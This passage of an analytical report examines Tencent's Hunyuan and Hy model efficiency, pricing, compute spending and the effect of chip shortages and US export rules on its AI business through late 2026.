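| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | December 2025 | 406 | 32 | 8% |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | 295 | 21 | 7% |
| Hy4 | November 2026 | 770 | 49 | 6% |
| Hy4 flash | November 2026 | 224 | 12 | 5% |

Hy3 needs less than 40% as much computation per token as TurboS. Tencent Technical Engineering's *Tencent Hunyuan Launches Hy3 Preview* reports 40% faster inference. If the comparison is with Hunyuan 2.0, the drop from 32 to 21 billion activated parameters could account for the entire speedup.

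Hy4 reversed the trend. Tencent says in *Hy4 Preview*, its notes for the version released in August 2026, that it scaled up the model's size, the length of text it can handle and its training data. Hy4 activates more than twice as many parameters as Hy3 and almost as many as TurboS. TurboS relied on Mamba layers for long texts, but the specifications of Hy4, Tencent's current flagship, no longer include them. Tencent instead adapted a form of sparse attention from DeepSeek. An indexing step that takes little computation picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the model calculates full attention only over those, which are about 0.2% of a million-token text.

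Tencent also had the preview version of Hy4 look for bottlenecks in its own inference software. Tencent reported that the resulting changes raised throughput by 31.8%. Applied to all of Hy4's traffic, the changes would save about a quarter of the GPUs. But Tencent listed overlong reasoning and excessive checking, which both use extra tokens, among the preview's known faults.

The finished Hy4 ranks among the better open models in Tencent's own tests. Tencent reported that in a blind comparison on 579 financial tasks, 213 finance professionals gave Hy4 an average score of 3.04. They gave DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, from two other Chinese companies, 2.68 each. Hy4's lead over DeepSeek is narrow, and Flash belongs to DeepSeek's cheaper line.

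Hy4 flash, which Tencent launched on 16 November 2026, comes closest to what Lau proposed in May 2025. Tencent distilled it from Hy4 and then used reinforcement learning to shorten its output on complete tasks by about half, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯发布Hy4 flash* (2026). Its key-value cache is about a sixth the size of Hy4's and 1/24 the size of Hy3's, partly because for every layer of sparse attention, three others attend only to a short window of recent text, according to Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026). Of Hy4 flash's 224 billion parameters, 64 billion are in Engram, a lookup table that stores information about short runs of tokens and takes very little computation to use. DeepSeek's researchers introduced that technique too.

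Tencent charges 0.5 yuan ($0.07) per million input tokens and 2 yuan ($0.28) per million output tokens for Hy4 flash. Hy4 costs 12 times as much for input (6 yuan) and 9 times as much for output (18 yuan). Hy4 activates only about four times as many parameters, so the rest of the price gap must come from other savings in Hy4 flash, such as its smaller cache and 4-bit parameters, or from a lower profit margin on it. On Tencent's internal test of office work, the average task cost a twentieth as much with Hy4 flash as with Hy4.

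Hy4 flash is somewhat less capable than Hy4. EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026) reported that it scored 52.2 points to Hy4's 56.2 in one comparison by Tencent, while Hy4 cost about 24 times as much. The gap is wider in factual knowledge. Before post-training, Hy4 flash correctly answered 37.5% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and Hy4 answered 57.2%. Tencent recommends Hy4 for long software projects. For slides and spreadsheets, many users would probably accept the weaker model, especially in an app that can search the web for facts.

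Hy4 flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day, according to a headline carried on TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). That is about three times as many tokens as Tencent used to train TurboS. The model activates only 12 billion parameters, so at two operations per activated parameter per token, the first day's use took as much as 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a fifth of TurboS's whole training run. The true figure is lower because cached input needs little new computation. The launch offers, which included free use in Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy, must also have raised demand. Even so, at that rate Hy4 flash could use as much computation in five days as Tencent used to train TurboS.

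## The case that chips still held Tencent back, and the spending rise of 2026

Tencent's efficiency work may have been a way of coping with a shortage of computing power that continued to limit its AI business. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Tencent's own executives.

### Cloud customers and the GPU shortage

In March 2025 Tencent acknowledged that its cloud business was growing more slowly because the company was keeping GPUs for its own products. On the November call, Lau said that Tencent puts internal use first when AI chips are scarce and that cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage, according to Sun in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. Mo and Goh, in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*, took his remarks as a sign that US export restrictions were hampering Chinese companies' expansion.

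According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*, chip supply held back Tencent's growth on the mainland, while outside China the company was still deploying Nvidia's A100 and H100, which US rules bar from the Chinese market. The comparison is rough, but Tencent could presumably use the same inference software in both places, so better software had not been enough to remove the constraint at home.

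Lau did not say how much revenue Tencent had lost. Business services, the segment that includes the cloud, still grew by a percentage in the teens that quarter. A year later, after Tencent had added a great deal of computing power, its cloud revenue was up 35%, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Faster growth would be expected if chips had been the limit, but the two figures don't cover quite the same business, and cloud prices had risen in the meantime because memory and processors were in short supply across the industry.

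### Spending below the guidance in 2025

Tencent's capital expenditure fell to 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, down 24% from a year earlier. On the November call, Tencent (2025) also lowered its guidance for the year from a low-teens percentage of revenue to a lower share, though it still expected to spend more than in 2024. About a third of the quarter's fall reflected heavy construction spending a year earlier, which was unrelated to chips. Tencent attributed the rest, an 18% drop in spending on operating items such as servers, to changes in the supply chain.

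Later results imply that Tencent's capital expenditure for the whole of 2025 was about 79.2 billion yuan. It spent 166.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up about 179% from a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). That implies about 59.6 billion in the same months of 2025, and the fourth quarter added 19.6 billion.

| Period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Share of revenue (own calculation) |
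|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76.8 | 12% |
| 2025 | about 79 | 10.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.0 | 7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 19.6 | 10% |
| First half of 2026 | 84.7 | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

Tencent's target was to spend a "low teens" percentage of revenue. It fell short by about 19 billion yuan if that meant 13%, or by less than 4 billion if it meant 11%. Spending grew by only about 3% that year, though the company had planned a larger rise.

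A JPMorgan analyst asked whether the lower figure reflected the supply of AI chips, a change of strategy or a lower forecast of token use. Lau ruled out the last two and attributed it to chip availability, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). His answer seriously weakens the efficiency explanation, because he had the chance to say that better software had reduced the number of GPUs Tencent needed and did not.

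He did have a motive for blaming supply. A Morgan Stanley analyst had just asked whether Tencent was too cautious and might lose the market for AI apps to companies with better models or bigger budgets. It was more comfortable to say that Tencent couldn't get the chips than that it had decided not to buy them. But Tencent clearly had the money. Its free cash flow that quarter, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, was 58.5 billion yuan, more than four times its capital expenditure.

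Lau said on the same call that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use. The two statements are compatible because Tencent was turning away cloud customers to keep its own products supplied. Whether that supply was enough also depended on Tencent's plans, which were about to grow.

By then the Chinese government was also restricting supply. In July 2025 the US had told Nvidia that it would license sales of the H20 again, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, and The Information (2025) reported that Beijing had called in the country's biggest technology companies to discuss whether they should be allowed to buy it. Beijing may therefore have caused some of the scarcity Lau described.

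### A weak team and poor data

ByteDance and Alibaba worked under the same chip rules as Tencent, so it is hard to explain Tencent's position among Chinese companies by those rules. Yuanbao did not stay at the top of the download chart, and ByteDance's Doubao remained well ahead of it. Lau said in November 2025 that no Chinese model was decisively better than the others and that Tencent was not really behind. In January 2026 Pony Ma told staff that the company had been slow in AI.

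By then Tencent had begun to rebuild the Hunyuan team. The Information reported in December that Tencent was hiring researchers from ByteDance, and observed that it had seemed to be mostly sitting on the sidelines. That month Tencent also made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on AI agents, its chief AI scientist.

Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud division, has said that the data used to train earlier Hunyuan models was poor. On the March 2026 call, Lau said Tencent's fixes included better data, a revamped team and new training infrastructure. He said the company had needed to rebuild the Hunyuan team from scratch.

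More GPUs would not have fixed Tencent's poor training data. A model learns less from each hour of computation when its training text is repetitive or inaccurate, so Tencent was probably wasting some of the training capacity it had. This slightly weakens the case that Tencent used its compute efficiently, because poor data can undo much of the benefit of a very efficient model design like TurboS's.

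Talent and chips overlap as causes, however. Mitchell said in March that Tencent had been short of AI talent, and that ample computing power was one of the things that had helped it recruit. Researchers who want to train large models will tend to avoid a company that can't give them the GPUs.

### From March to November 2026

Tencent made the change of policy public on its March 2026 call. It had spent 18 billion yuan on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in 2025, including 7 billion in the last quarter, so the increase had started before Ma's speech. Lau expected spending on new AI products to more than double in 2026. Tencent also said it would probably buy back fewer shares than in 2025 to help pay for this.

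Mitchell said more computing power would arrive through the year, especially in the second half, from leased capacity, Chinese GPUs, and higher-end imported GPUs, "which are now becoming available again". Lau added that Tencent would rather buy than lease, because leasing means paying someone else's profit margin, but that it sometimes had to lease because of supply and regulation. The restrictions therefore made some of Tencent's computing more expensive as well as scarcer.

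Lau said in March that Tencent had already ordered substantially more computing power. Its results, published in May and August, show that it spent about 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Mitchell later described payments in both the second and third quarters as abnormally high. The timing is equally consistent with the supply explanation and a change of mind, since the orders grew as imported chips became available again, and Ma's speech, the new team and Tencent's first agent products came in the same few months.

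In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan, up 527% from a year earlier and far above the 55.4 billion forecast reported by Eastmoney. The percentage overstates the change because spending in the third quarter of 2025 was that year's lowest. Spending was a little more than double that of the last quarter of 2024, when Tencent was buying heavily. Lau also said that equipment prices were high in 2026, so some of the increase went to higher prices rather than more computing.

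Free cash flow fell to minus 69.1 billion yuan. It would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing power, which 智东西 calculated at 86 billion. Tencent's cash accounts treat these as operating costs, separate from the 65.1 billion it paid for capital expenditure. The prepayments are less alarming than a loss because Tencent will receive computing for them later. But companies seldom pay so far ahead for something they can easily get when they need it, so the sum suggests that Tencent was still worried about supply.

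Mitchell expected payments for capital expenditure to stay near their peak through 2027 and then decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, these payments would total about 260 billion yuan a year, more than three times what Tencent spent in 2025. He said Tencent had signed long-term contracts, so prepayments, a separate use of cash, should shrink.

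The cost of new AI products has begun to reduce Tencent's profit. Adjusted operating profit fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, while revenue rose 8%. Without those products, profit would have risen 8% to 83.3 billion yuan.

### WorkBuddy's demand for tokens

Much of the new computing power serves WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent. By early November it had more than 10 million daily users and was processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Tencent says this makes it China's most heavily used AI product by token count.

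That is roughly 10 million tokens per user per day. The average TurboS answer in Tencent's 2025 test was about 1,200 tokens long. The comparison is loose because WorkBuddy's total presumably includes input, much of it cached, since an agent rereads the same documents and instructions at every step. Even so, agents have raised demand per person by far more than any saving in computation per token that Tencent has reported. Lau correctly predicted in May 2025 that agents would need many more tokens than chatbots.

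WorkBuddy also earns money, which Yuanbao largely didn't. WorkBuddy's annualized revenue was more than $500 million in the week before the November call, and its third-quarter revenue was over five times that of the second quarter. At 100 trillion tokens a day, however, $500 million a year is only about 1.4 cents per million tokens, a fifth of what Tencent charges developers for input to Hy4 flash. WorkBuddy may be profitable if most of its tokens are cached input, but with so little revenue per token, Tencent needs very efficient inference whether or not chips are scarce.

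Some of Tencent's other demand was weaker than planned. Lau said that its investment in Yuanbao had fallen short of expectations and that the company had cut spending on the app. Xiaowei, the AI assistant that Tencent is testing inside Weixin, has 30 million daily users and runs on a specialized model that is cheap to operate. 郑 (2026) reported in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* that, according to Tencent's management, opening Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion Weixin users would still cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had cost earlier in the year. Xiaowei so far reaches only about 2% of those users, but if the forecast holds, it will be the best support yet for Lau's argument of May 2025 that smaller models could serve very many people without a matching number of GPUs.

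### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips in other countries. Earlier controls mainly stopped chips from entering China, so a Chinese company could still rent an Nvidia cluster in Malaysia and train a model on it remotely. The department said the new rule was meant to prevent this. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence to obtain the most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the measure as an interim final rule that also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

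In March, Mitchell had listed leasing as one of three sources of computing power, so the rule threatened part of Tencent's plan. Two days after the rule came out, Lau told analysts that every Chinese company now had less access to advanced computing, whether it rented or built abroad. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to release. He thought Chinese chips were fully adequate for inference because the models were so efficient.

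This nearly reverses his position of May 2025, when he was confident about chips for training and saw inference as the larger need. Tencent has since released Hunyuan 2.0, Hy3 and Hy4, so his earlier assurance may have been accurate. It may also have stopped being true since then. Hy4 is much larger than Hy3, and Tencent presumably trained it partly on computing power acquired after May 2025.

Training is harder than inference to move to weaker chips. In pre-training, thousands of GPUs work on one model and constantly exchange results, so slow chips or connections hold up the whole cluster. Inference doesn't need one large cluster, so if a Chinese chip is half as fast, Tencent can use two, provided it can get enough chips and electricity.

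### Chinese chips and the value of efficiency

Mitchell said Chinese chips could already run Hy4 flash efficiently and were producing far more tokens than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier. He had not seen the restrictions hurt the cloud business, though two days was too short a time to tell. He also said Tencent could run both WorkBuddy's models and the models it offers cloud customers on Chinese chips that the US rules don't cover. He did not say how much of that work already ran on them.

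Hy4 flash suits weaker chips because it activates few parameters and has a small cache. This efficiency lets Tencent choose from more suppliers, which is especially useful because export controls limit what it can buy. Moving inference to Chinese chips could also free some imported GPUs for training, though H20s would be of little use for that.

Tencent is the largest shareholder of Enflame, a Chinese maker of AI chips, and accounted for about 78% of Enflame's direct sales in 2025, according to Eastmoney. The stake gives Tencent a financial reason to speak well of Chinese chips, but the purchases show that it is using them in some quantity.

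Lau responded to worries about the spending by saying that efficiency gains keep raising the value of equipment Tencent has already bought. According to Yicai Global, he said computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year. At that rate, a data centre finished at the end of 2026 would produce four times as many tokens by the end of 2028 with the same chips. Lau expected this, together with lower equipment prices, to improve Tencent's finances markedly from 2028.

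As in 2025, growth in demand could cancel the gain, unless Tencent can charge for the extra tokens. WorkBuddy's revenue grew fivefold in one quarter. That pace won't last, but for now, doubling efficiency each year is much too slow for Tencent to stop buying chips. Lau's forecast for 2028 depends at least as much on slower growth in demand as on better software.

### How analysts have read the record

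In November 2025, the investment research firm Morningstar argued that Tencent's third-quarter results helped to dispel fears that US chip restrictions could derail its AI plans, because advertising revenue had grown 21% despite the limits on GPU purchases. But Tencent had protected advertising first when it rationed its chips, and better ad targeting is weak evidence that it could train a leading language model or supply its cloud customers.

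The US Commerce Department has acted against data centres in third countries, which shows that it thinks the supply of chips still matters. Lau's warning about the next model is strong evidence for supporters of the controls because it comes from the company affected. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) summarized his view that the US embargo would slow AI down but Chinese suppliers would catch up.

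Critics of the controls can cite the Tencent executives' statement that the new restrictions would speed up the development of Chinese chips by concentrating research there. Analysts at Changjiang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, also expect Chinese chips to keep gaining market share as foreign supply tightens, Eastmoney reported. But a larger share of the Chinese market would not by itself make those chips good enough for training, where Lau expects the delay. Tencent released Hy4 about four months after Hy3, so a much longer wait for Hy4's successor would be the first visible sign that the new rule has slowed Tencent's model development.
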